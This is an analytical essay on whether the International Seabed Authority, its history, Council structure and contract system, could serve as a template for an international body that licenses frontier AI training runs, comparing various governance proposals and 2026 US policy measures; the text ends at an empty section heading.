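# The International Seabed Authority as a template for licensing frontier AI training runs

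## Background: the Seabed Authority and AI training runs

The International Seabed Authority is a treaty organisation in Kingston, Jamaica, that controls mineral activities on the ocean floor beyond the limits of national jurisdiction. A state or company that wants to explore that floor for metals must first sign a contract with the Authority, which acts on behalf of mankind as a whole. Governments might be able to copy this arrangement for artificial intelligence (AI) by setting up an AI licensing body, whose permission a developer would need before training one of the most capable models. No such body exists today, but the Authority has existed since 1994 and has already met many of the problems one would face, such as who may apply, who vouches for the applicant, how to judge harm in advance, and what to do about a state that does not join.

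The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea established the International Seabed Authority. Part XI of the Convention covers the seabed, ocean floor and subsoil beyond national jurisdiction, which lawyers call "the Area".

### From Pardo's speech to the 1994 Agreement

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked a committee of the General Assembly to consider "some form of international jurisdiction and control" over the deep seabed. Pardo argued that new technology was opening the ocean floor, and that the states that possessed it would divide the floor among themselves, for profit and for military use, unless governments acted first. The minutes, published as the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), also record the opposite view, in a complaint by a member of the US House of Representatives that Pardo read out.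 The congressman had said that there was no rush and that new legal barriers would deter investment "even before capabilities and resources are developed". Both positions also appear in arguments about regulating AI.

Egede and Charles (2021) conclude in *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction* that Pardo overestimated how close large-scale seabed mining was. He asked whether it might begin within a decade, and it did not. He took his figures from a book by John L. Mero, who calculated that the mineral lumps on the Pacific floor held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. Egede and Charles also record a shrewder judgement by Pardo, that technologically advanced states would reject a body in which small states had the same vote as large ones. He therefore wanted a special agency,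 rather than the General Assembly, to hold the seabed in trust.

The idea became UN policy in 1970, when the General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor*. The Assembly's voting record shows 108 states in favour, none against and 14 abstaining. The first principle, as reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, makes the deep seabed and its resources "the common heritage of mankind", which means roughly that nobody may own them and everybody should benefit from their use. The preamble affirms that an area beyond national jurisdiction exists but leaves its precise limits for later.

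Turning the principles into a treaty took until 1982. More than 150 countries negotiated, and on 30 April of that year they adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against. In a statement of 9 July 1982, now on the website of the Reagan Library (1982), President Ronald Reagan accepted most of the text, including the rules on navigation, and refused to sign because of the part on seabed mining. He objected that Part XI

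- would deter mining, and gave qualified companies no assured access to sites;
- gave the United States too small a role in decisions, and allowed amendments to bind it without its approval;
- forced companies to hand over private technology, and might let national liberation movements share in the proceeds.

Reagan said that the states that had voted no or abstained produced more than 60 per cent of world output. He also conceded that markets did not yet justify mining the seabed, so the dispute was over the terms for an industry that did not exist.

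In July 1994, a few months before the Convention came into force, governments settled most of the dispute over Part XI by adopting an agreement on its "implementation" that changed it substantially. Egede and Charles list the subjects it altered: the Authority's mining arm, technology transfer, economic assistance, decision-making, production policy, the financial terms of contracts and the review of the system. The agreement removed compulsory technology transfer and the production limits that would have protected mines on land. It also shifted power from the Assembly, where every member has a vote, towards the smaller Council. Part XI and the 1994 Agreement now form a single instrument, and the Agreement prevails where they conflict.

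Jaeckel (2024), in *The Area and the Role of the International Seabed Authority*, considers that the changes jeopardised the common heritage principle in practice while keeping its name, and Egede and Charles call it "watered down". That seems a fair description of the text, but the alternative was probably an Authority without most of the countries that had the technology to mine and the money to pay for it. The United States did not join even after the changes. A treaty on AI would start from a similar position, since a few states are home to most of the leading developers and could demand large concessions for joining.

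### Nodules and where they lie

Pardo had polymetallic nodules in mind, and most contractors still look for them. He described them as shaped "like potatoes", from half a centimetre to 25 centimetres across, lying on the ocean floor at depths of 1,500 to 6,000 metres. They contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1967, the highest known concentration of each metal in any nodule was 57.1 per cent for manganese, 2.9 per cent for copper, 2.4 per cent for nickel and 2.1 per cent for cobalt. The expedition of HMS Challenger found the first nodules in 1873.

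Nodules sit on the sediment or half buried in it, so a mining company would collect them with a vehicle that crawls over the seabed. The main deposits are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a vast area of the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. The Authority also issues contracts for polymetallic sulphides, which form around hydrothermal vents, and cobalt-rich ferromanganese crusts, which build up on underwater mountains.

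### The Authority's organs

All parties to the Convention are automatically members of the Authority and sit in its Assembly. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Assembly sets general policy and the budget, elects the Council, and approves rules after the Council has adopted them. The Assembly is formally the supreme organ, but the Council makes most of the important decisions. Its 36 members approve each applicant's plan of work (the programme of activities that becomes part of the contract), draft the rules, and supervise contractors.

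Council seats go to states partly according to their economic stake in the minerals. The 1994 Agreement divides them among five groups:

| Group | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Major consumers or net importers of the metals found in the Area |
| B | 4 | States with the largest investments in seabed activities, made directly or through their nationals |
| C | 4 | Major net exporters of the same metals, including at least two developing states that depend on them |
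| D | 6 | Developing states with special interests |
| E | 18 | States chosen so that the whole Council is geographically balanced |

Jaeckel finds the arrangement odd for a body meant to serve all mankind. Many international organisations have a small executive council, but it usually has a narrow task, whereas this one holds most of the power. The groups also reflect what mattered to negotiators in 1994. No seats are reserved for states whose main concern is the marine environment, although by July 2026 46 countries had called for a moratorium or precautionary pause on mining. Anyone designing similar groups for AI would have to decide whether chip makers, the home states of developers and countries that only use the models each deserve one, and guess whether the same interests would still matter thirty years later.

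The Legal and Technical Commission is the expert body. Its 41 members, elected by the Council, review applications, examine contractors' annual reports, assess environmental effects and advise the Council. The Secretariat, under a Secretary-General, runs the organisation from day to day and deals with contractors between meetings. A Finance Committee advises on money. Disputes go to a separate court in Hamburg, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which has a Seabed Disputes Chamber to hear them.

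The last organ is the Enterprise, a company that would belong to the Authority and mine the seabed on mankind's behalf. It has never mined anything. Its interim director-general, currently Egede's co-author Eden Charles, is preparing for it to operate independently of the Secretariat once the Council allows it.

### The scale of the system in 2026

The Authority is tiny for a body with jurisdiction over much of the planet's surface. It had 172 members on 31 March 2026 (171 states and the European Union), according to the annual report of the International Seabed Authority (2026). Its Secretariat had 57 established posts. Its budget for 2025 and 2026 combined was $26.4 million, most of it from members' contributions, and it expected contractors' fees to supply about 18 per cent of its revenue. A voluntary fund that helps experts from developing countries attend the Legal and Technical Commission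 and the Finance Committee had no money left. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted representatives of 85 member states, about half the membership, at the Assembly of July 2026.

On the same date in March, 31 exploration contracts were in force: 19 for nodules, 8 for sulphides and 4 for crusts. The Authority signed the newest, with the Indian government, in September 2025. The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists all the contractors, which include governments or ministries, state research institutes, and companies sponsored by small island states such as Nauru and Tonga. Chinese bodies hold five contracts, more than any other country's. All but two of the nodule contracts are for sites in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Twenty-one contractors hold the 31 contracts. *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining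 Moratorium* (2026), a July press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, gives the same number of contractors.

All of these contracts are for exploration, meaning surveying and testing. The Authority has never authorised exploitation, meaning commercial mining, and had still not adopted rules for it in October 2026. That month, *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) described how the United States had begun to license mining under its own law. In March 2026 the Council gave six of the earliest contractors another five years to explore, under contracts that date from 2001 and that it had already extended twice.

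The Authority's record is good evidence of how an international body admits companies, keeps track of them and writes rules for them. It is much weaker evidence of how such a body would control an industry at full production. This matters for AI because a licensing body would be set up after companies had already begun frontier training runs.

### Training runs, compute and weights

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The model begins as an enormous set of numbers with more or less arbitrary values. The developer's computers repeatedly feed it text, images or other material, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce that error. The final numbers, called the model weights, are the valuable product of the run, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

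Compute means either computer chips or the number of arithmetic operations they perform. A common rule of thumb for large language models is that the number of operations in a training run equals six times the number of weights in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations.

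A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10²⁵ operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the model's provider. The model in the example falls below the threshold but would cross it if trained on twice as much data.

A threshold would mark where an AI licensing body's powers begin, as the outer edge of national jurisdiction does for the Authority. The seabed boundary has been slow to draw. By the end of March 2026, more than 55 years after the General Assembly left the matter open, only 20 members had deposited charts or coordinates showing the outer limits of their continental shelves. A numerical threshold can be set far more quickly, but it goes out of date. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more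 developers cross a fixed threshold, and models below it may gain capabilities that only models above it had before.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains them. In an AI version of the seabed system, the frontier developer would take the contractor's place and would need permission for a large training run.

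### Contracts with companies

Most treaty bodies deal only with states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear plants under agreements with governments, and the company that runs a plant answers to its national regulator. By contrast, a private company can sign a contract with the Authority, report to it every year and take it to court. The Authority's regulations bind contractors as well as member states, and Jaeckel points out that no member can opt out of them, which is highly unusual even among the few international organisations that can make binding rules. A company still needs a member state to sponsor it and take responsibility for supervising it, but its right to explore comes from the Authority.

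That right is also firmer than an ordinary licence. A national mining regulator can often alter a licence's conditions, but the Authority generally needs the contractor's agreement to change a contract. This gives companies certainty but leaves the regulator less able to respond to new knowledge. When the Council tightened the environmental rules for nodule exploration in 2013, it did not ask for existing contracts to be renegotiated. Jaeckel assumes that earlier contractors still work under the weaker standards, though this is hard to check because the contracts are confidential. An exploration contract lasts 15 years. Little has happened commercially on the seabed in that time, so this rigidity has so far done little harm, but an AI developer would go through many generations of models during 15 years of fixed terms.

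## Proposals to license AI training runs internationally

Researchers and campaigners have proposed dozens of international organisations for AI, but very few would decide whether a particular company may train a particular model. Most proposals leave that decision to national governments and have an international body write common standards or check that governments apply them. By contrast, the Authority's own Council approves every plan of work.

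### What an AI licensing body would have to do

An AI licensing body would need to

1. define which training runs need permission;
2. receive an application before the run begins;
3. judge whether the run is acceptable;
4. attach conditions, such as tests during the run or better protection for the model weights;
5. check that developers keep to their conditions, and that nobody trains without a licence;
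6. stop runs that break the rules and punish those responsible.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the most detail on what an application would contain and how it would be judged. At first a company would only notify its government of a planned run. Later it would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do before they build a power plant. It would set out the capabilities and risks the company expects, its security measures and its testing plans. If the regulator could not be confident that the risks were low enough, the run would not go ahead. Belfield does not specify how low the risks must be. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments agreed to work on defining severe risk, but that agreement does not give officials a standard for judging applications.

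Nearly every proposal uses a compute threshold for the first task, because developers can estimate compute before training. Regulators would rather act on what a model can do, but developers often learn that only after training it.

The caseload might be small. In 2024, Belfield expected governance to focus on five to ten companies, each capable of a frontier run only once or twice a year, which implies 5 to 20 applications annually. The number would depend on whether further training of an existing model counted as a new run. Even so, a few dozen good specialists could probably read every application, if the licensing body could hire them away from the developers.

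### Who would give permission

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential proposal, whose eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It outlines four institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, a governance organisation to set safety standards, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. The governance organisation, which comes closest to a licensing body, would also help states adopt the standards and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper mentions licences once, in a list of ways to monitor compliance, and does not describe how anyone would apply for one.

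Belfield's four institutions are more closely linked. National regulators would assess frontier training runs and eventually require approval before they begin. An International AI Agency would align the national rules and monitor companies and data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar states from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. Finally, the United States and its allies might carry out frontier training themselves, in a partnership with companies.

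The chips agreement is the most useful part for designing a licensing body, because it gives states a reason to join. The Authority has no comparable leverage over states outside the Convention. But that leverage depends on how well chips are controlled. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned the head of the chip designer Nvidia about the diversion of its chips to China.

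Campaign groups have been more willing to propose licensing outright. PauseAI, which wants to halt the training of more powerful models, proposed an International AI Safety Agency that would itself approve deployments and new training runs above a certain size. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, includes this agency among 49 proposals for new bodies. Of these, PauseAI's proposal is the closest to the Authority's system, but it gives little detail about who would sit on the agency, what an applicant would submit and how it could appeal.

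ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes licensing in more detail but assigns it to national regulators. A developer would need a training licence, a large data centre would need a compute licence, and anyone building on a licensed model would need an application licence, granted automatically if the application added no significant capability. Applicants for training licences would have to present plans for reducing risk and procedures for shutting a system down. The regulator could revoke licences, delete models and pursue criminal charges. ControlAI would also ban some models, including superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks), regardless of what their developers promised.

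The compute licence would begin at 10¹⁷ operations per second. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips can reach that speed on paper, but would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which the training licence begins. ControlAI's proposal would therefore require licences for many data centres that could not train a frontier model alone in any useful time. This would make it harder to split a run among small sites, but the regulator would have to license far more than the handful of frontier developers.

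Other groups would ban large training runs rather than license them. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, published a draft titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and track chips to verify the ban. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times that limit. Maas and Villalobos also describe a proposal by Miotti for a single international facility, which would be the only one allowed to train models above a threshold.

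*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a treaty to which states would add protocols. One protocol would exempt low-risk AI, require higher-risk AI to be licensed under common safety standards, and allow very high-risk AI only under tighter restrictions.

| Proposal | What would need permission | Who would decide | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Training, and later release | National regulators, under international monitoring | About 10²⁶ operations, rising over time |
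| PauseAI | Training and deployment | An international agency | A certain size of run |
| ControlAI | Training, large data centres and applications | National regulators | 10²⁵ operations for training |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Higher-risk AI | Signatory states, using common standards | Level of risk |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Nothing above the limit, where training is banned | A coalition of states | 10²⁴ operations |

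A different approach would ration compute. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests that governments auction compute permits, as the European Union does for carbon emissions, and weight them by risk so that safer developers pay less. This would avoid judging each run, which is useful because so little is known about a model in advance. However, a carbon market works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, whereas one reckless training run could do more damage than a hundred careful ones.

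### Which institutions the proposals copy

Nuclear governance is the most common model for these proposals, and many writers ask for "an IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections, sets standards and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Belfield thinks the comparison suits training because a frontier run needs huge, visible and expensive equipment from very few suppliers. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

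*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the other popular templates: the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the European physics laboratory CERN, health partnerships, financial standard-setters and arms control treaties. Schemes that certify a whole country's regulation draw on aviation, while those that would pool research draw on CERN.

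These bodies leave the licensing of companies to their member states. The Authority is unusual among possible precedents in having licensed companies itself for 25 years, so one might expect the literature on AI to discuss it.

The International Seabed Authority barely features in proposals to license AI training runs, and there appears to be no sustained proposal for an AI body modelled on it. Maas and Villalobos (2023) survey 35 institutions that writers on AI commonly cite and 24 more that they consider promising but neglected, and the Authority is in neither group. They report that Nemitz pointed to the institutions under the Law of the Sea Convention as a model, including an international court to enforce a treaty on AI. They also list the law of the sea tribunal among the bodies that their review does not cover. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws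 on the Convention, alongside rules on safety at sea, as an example of how to govern aviation and shipping.

The Authority has been neglected, probably for two reasons. People who worry about dangerous AI look for precedents in weapons control, while the Authority deals with minerals and money. It also has no record of controlling a working industry, though that is a weak reason to ignore how it admits applicants.

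### Objections to international licensing

The most practical objection is that an international body would be too slow. Critics cited by Maas and Villalobos point out that the IAEA was founded in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons only with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gained stronger verification powers in 1997. Forty years looks far too long for AI. Belfield finds the IAEA's gradual growth encouraging because it shows that a weak body can become a strong one, but this assumes that the body would become strong before the most serious risks arrive. Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller groups of frontier states may have to deal with urgent risks first. They concede that states joining later might be less willing to accept rules they did not help write.

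States may also refuse to give up the power. Erdélyi and Goldsmith, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), expected them to be reluctant to delegate decisions on such a sensitive subject. They concluded that an organisation with binding powers would suit AI better in the long run but should begin with informal guidance. Drexel and Depp, cited in the same review by Maas and Villalobos, think governments would find intrusive oversight prohibitively hard to negotiate, even if it worked technically. Inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets, and each government would suspect the others of cheating.

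A related criticism is that governments agree less about AI than they did about nuclear weapons. Belfield replies that there is "a remarkable degree of agreement" that frontier AI could threaten national security. That was a fair reading of 2024, but it has since become a weak argument for a treaty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts how international meetings on AI moved from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption. In 2026 the US government became much more worried about frontier models and responded by restricting access to them on its own authority.

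Some critics would oppose licensing even if governments could agree on it. Howard argues that central control of frontier AI would favour companies that are already powerful and criminals willing to steal models. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* similarly argues that licensing within the United States could protect established firms from new competitors. The James Madison Institute adds that when a company needs a government's approval to earn revenue, the government can extract concessions unrelated to safety, such as limits on what a model may say. An international council could do the same, though a bargain among 36 states would be harder to hide than private pressure from one government.

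The worry about competition is weaker for frontier runs than for AI in general. Only very rich companies can afford them, and applying for a license would cost a tiny amount compared with the chips. The worry would matter more if thresholds stayed fixed while training became cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching the performance of a $100 million model would cost $1 million four years later. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for all four of his institutions.

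*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) argues that a single powerful body has advantages if it can adapt and has a manageable mandate, but that a badly designed one could make matters worse. The Authority's slow progress on its mining rules is a fair example of this concern.

### Permission to train and permission to release

A regulator decides on a release licence after training, when it can test the model. By then, the developer's staff may already be using the model, and a thief may be able to copy its weights. With a training licence, the regulator decides before training starts, so it can stop the model from being built, but it must rely on forecasts of what the model will do.

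The Authority likewise separates exploration from exploitation. Exploration is less harmful because a contractor can find a rich site without disturbing much of it. A training run can itself produce a dangerous model, so copying the Authority's light treatment of exploration would be a mistake.

In practice, governments have first addressed the release of AI models rather than their training. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order under which companies may give the US government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly creates no mandatory licence or clearance. Just Security points out that the president could not have imposed one without statutory authority.

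Ten days later the Commerce Department used what authority it had under export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model Mythos 5. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

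Lawfare's article and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both call the result a licensing system in practice. The latter reports that the administration completed its "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish it. According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had used against Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes this as the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact.

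That criticism seems right, and it is the best recent argument for rules that applicants can read beforehand. The episode also shows why other countries might want an international body, since their citizens lost access to a model because of a decision their governments had no say in. But a single government acted within days, and no treaty organisation is likely to act that quickly.

In October the administration unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Neither measure requires developers to get permission before a training run.

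Hashim and colleagues compare three bills in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers but sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains, included penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. *The Frontier Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that emergency orders under it could suspend training as well as deployment.
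- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use.

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to controlling training. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or the inputs to their development. It could use these powers to stop a planned run without issuing licences. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but emergency powers to halt models would begin almost immediately. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

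Any of these schemes would need enough competent staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says of a similar plan that a requirement to pass tests before release binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It suggests that, with about five frontier laboratories to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. An international body would face the same shortage of specialists and would have to recruit from the few countries that have many.

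The United Nations has so far concentrated on evidence and discussion. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) acknowledged the UN's limited technical capacity and advised it to propose an international regime that would give less powerful countries a voice. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly established both in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess research without prescribing policy, and the dialogue lets governments and others exchange views. Technology executives urged the UN to act on AI in September 2026, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can grant or refuse permission for a training run.

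## The legal basis for licensing: seabed, compute and model weights

On land, a mining company gets its rights from the state that governs the territory or from whoever owns the ground. No state governs the Area and nobody owns it, and Part XI of the Convention prevents that from changing, so a miner can get rights only from the Authority. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) sets out the rules as they stand after the 1994 Agreement. Article 136 makes the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Article 137 forbids states to claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and forbids states, companies and individuals to appropriate any part. It also vests in mankind all rights to the resources, and the Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Under Article 153, the Authority organises and controls exploration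 and exploitation, which only the Enterprise, member states and sponsored companies may carry out.

The contract also allows nodules to become property. While they lie on the seabed, the Convention calls them "resources", which nobody can sell. Once a contractor brings them up, they become "minerals", and the contractor takes title at that moment under an annex to the Convention. A company that collected nodules without a contract would get no such title, and member states would have a duty not to recognise its claim.

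Prospecting requires much less. A prospector tells the Authority roughly where it will search and promises in writing to follow the rules on training programmes and the marine environment. Several prospectors may search the same area at once. They gain no right to the minerals they find, although each may take a reasonable quantity for testing. An AI licensing body could treat small training runs similarly, requiring notice and a written promise to follow its rules but no licence application.

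### Common heritage and the states it binds

The parties to the Convention have agreed never to amend the basic principle of common heritage, nor to join any agreement that departs from it. What the principle requires is nevertheless unsettled. Völkerrechtsblog's *A New Liability Frontier?* (2025), an article by two specialists in the law of the sea, lists six elements:

- nobody may appropriate the Area;
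- rights in its resources belong to humankind;
- states may use it only for peaceful purposes;
- those who work there must protect the environment;
- states must share the benefits equitably;
- a system of common management governs it.

Mirasola (2024), in *Common Heritage as Public Trust*, finds reasonable agreement on only three points: no sovereignty, peaceful use, and at least some benefit for humanity. Common management, on which any licensing system depends, is not among them. Mirasola treats the need for an international organisation as an open question and notes that communist states opposed creating one in the early negotiations because they doubted it would be democratic.

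The agreed elements can also be read in different ways. Egede and Charles point out that "peaceful purposes" might exclude all military activity or only military activity that breaches the UN Charter, and that protecting the environment might mean mining carefully or not mining at all. Lawyers also disagree about whether mankind jointly owns the Area or only jointly manages it.

These uncertainties matter most for states outside the Convention. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so common heritage binds the United States only to the extent that it has also become customary international law, which arises when states generally follow a rule and accept it as law. According to Völkerrechtsblog, most legal opinion holds that it has. The Convention has 170 parties, counting the European Union, and the United States was a provisional member of the Authority from 1994 to 1998. American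 law on seabed mining also recognises an obligation to share the benefits.

The other side also has a respectable case. Mirasola records that, before most states had joined the Convention, many lawyers regarded common heritage as a political idea, and developed countries treated the 1970 declaration as a vague statement of policy. The United States has mainly understood the principle as a right of access to the seabed.

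The ban on sovereignty has the best claim to bind everyone, since it appears on both lists and the Nixon administration supported it years before the Convention existed. A duty to apply to the Authority is much harder to derive from custom, because the Authority exists only by treaty. Even Völkerrechtsblog, which assumes that custom binds the United States, accepts that the country could in theory meet its duty to share benefits through its own fund.

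An AI licensing body would start without any such basis in customary international law, so a state that stayed out of the treaty would owe it nothing. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, but only eighteen states have ratified it, and according to Mirasola none of them has a significant independent space programme. An AI treaty would have the same defect if the countries that host frontier developers did not join.

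### Four objects compared

Pardo made his proposal for the seabed outside every state's territory, where hardly anyone had yet invested. A training licence would apply to compute and model weights, which are very different.

| | Nodule field | AI chip | Data centre | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Location** | Ocean floor beyond any state's territory | Inside a state, but easy to ship | A fixed site inside a state | Any storage device, in many countries at once |
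| **Ownership** | Mankind, until a contractor recovers the nodules | A company, often not the one using it | A company, on land that a state governs | The developer, which relies heavily on secrecy |
| **Rivalry in use** | Only one miner can take a given nodule | One user's work displaces another's | Tenants share a limited capacity | Everyone with a copy can use it at once |
| **Exclusion** | By contract, though the sites are remote | Easy at first sale, harder after resale | Easy, through locks, accounts and power | Possible while secret, hardly possible after release |
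| **Copying** | Impossible | Needs a very advanced factory | Needs billions of dollars and many chips | Quick and nearly free |
| **Depletion** | Permanent on any human timescale | Wears out, but factories make more | Ages, but owners can refit it | None |
| **Visibility** | Ships are visible, the seabed is not | Small and hard to trace | Visible from space | Invisible |

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that regulators should concentrate on compute because of how it differs from data, algorithms and trained models. Chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so governments can detect them, count them and deny them to particular users. The other three are easy to share, and one person's use of them doesn't reduce what is available to others.

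Compute is the most practical thing to control, but that does not give an international body the right to control it. Part XI deals with scarcity, since each nodule can go to only one miner. Model weights are not scarce, because copying them does not use them up. Compute is scarce, but it comes from hardware that companies have designed, manufactured and bought, and markets already decide who gets it. The reason to license a training run is that the resulting model might be dangerous, which is not the basis for the Authority's powers.

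An AI licensing body would have to get its power from the states that host the data centres. Each member would probably pass a law forbidding large training runs without the body's approval, and enforce it through its own police and courts. A government could later regain full control of its data centres by repealing the law or leaving the treaty, whereas leaving the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a state no control of the international seabed.

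Some countries' consent would matter much more than others'. According to the research group Epoch AI, every site that has held the record for computing capacity since August 2024 is in the United States. A treaty that 170 other countries joined without the United States would therefore miss the largest sites, while an agreement between the United States and a handful of other hosts could cover most of them. Epoch AI also lists a site in the United Arab Emirates that may reach the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips by 2028, so the group of necessary hosts could grow.

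### Why a miner wants a contract and a developer might not

The Authority forbids unlicensed mining, but it also gives each contract holder the exclusive right to explore or exploit a particular category of minerals at a particular site. Article 153 requires security of tenure, so the Authority cannot freely change or end a contract. If the contractor eventually mines under an exploitation contract, it owns the minerals it brings up.

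Investors have good reasons to want exclusive rights, secure tenure and clear title to the minerals. A company may spend years mapping a nodule field, and without an exclusive right, a rival could wait for the results and mine the richest part. Banks are reluctant to lend against a site that the borrower might lose, and a manufacturer buying cobalt wants to know that nobody else can claim it. In 1982 Reagan complained that Part XI gave qualified companies no assured access to sites, and his objection was partly about this kind of security. Twenty-one contractors now hold contracts although none may yet mine commercially, which suggests that the terms are attractive.

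A frontier developer needs none of these things from an international body. It already owns its chips or rents them under an ordinary commercial contract, holds its training data, and will control the weights when the run ends. Two developers can train very similar models at the same time, and all either can lose to the other is customers. A training licence would only lift a prohibition that the treaty had created, and each developer would be freer without either.

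This is probably the most important weakness of the seabed analogy. Companies come to the Authority partly because it offers them an asset. They would come to an AI licensing body mainly because somebody made it costly to stay away. Several things could have that effect:

- *Chips.* Exporting states could refuse to supply countries that had not joined, as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement.
- *Markets.* Members could keep unlicensed models out of their markets, much as members of the Authority must not recognise claims to minerals that a company took without a contract.
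- *One approval in place of many.* A licence that every member accepted could save developers from a series of national reviews.
- *Protection from sudden bans.* Members could promise not to withdraw a licensed model without stated grounds and a hearing.

Security of tenure would have looked valuable to Anthropic in June 2026, when the Commerce Department made it withdraw two models at short notice. But it conflicts with the purpose of licensing. Secure tenure for a miner does limited harm if new evidence emerges slowly, whereas a regulator that discovers a dangerous capability halfway through a training run must be able to stop the run that day. Developers could reasonably get protection from arbitrary treatment, with a quick appeal and perhaps compensation, but no guarantee that they can finish a run.

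Market access seems the most promising reward. Each state already has the power to grant or refuse it, and it would affect developers in countries that stayed outside the treaty. It would do little to deter a government that wanted a model for its own military or intelligence services.

A licensing body could also make its licences valuable by limiting their number. If only ten large runs were allowed each year, each licence would be worth a great deal, and its holder would want the body to catch cheats. The limit would create some of the exclusivity that a seabed contract has naturally. It would also protect established developers from competition, and the body would need rules against hoarding. Part XI's rules against hoarding let the Authority refuse an application if the sponsoring state already holds too much of the surrounding seabed.

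### Other grounds for common control

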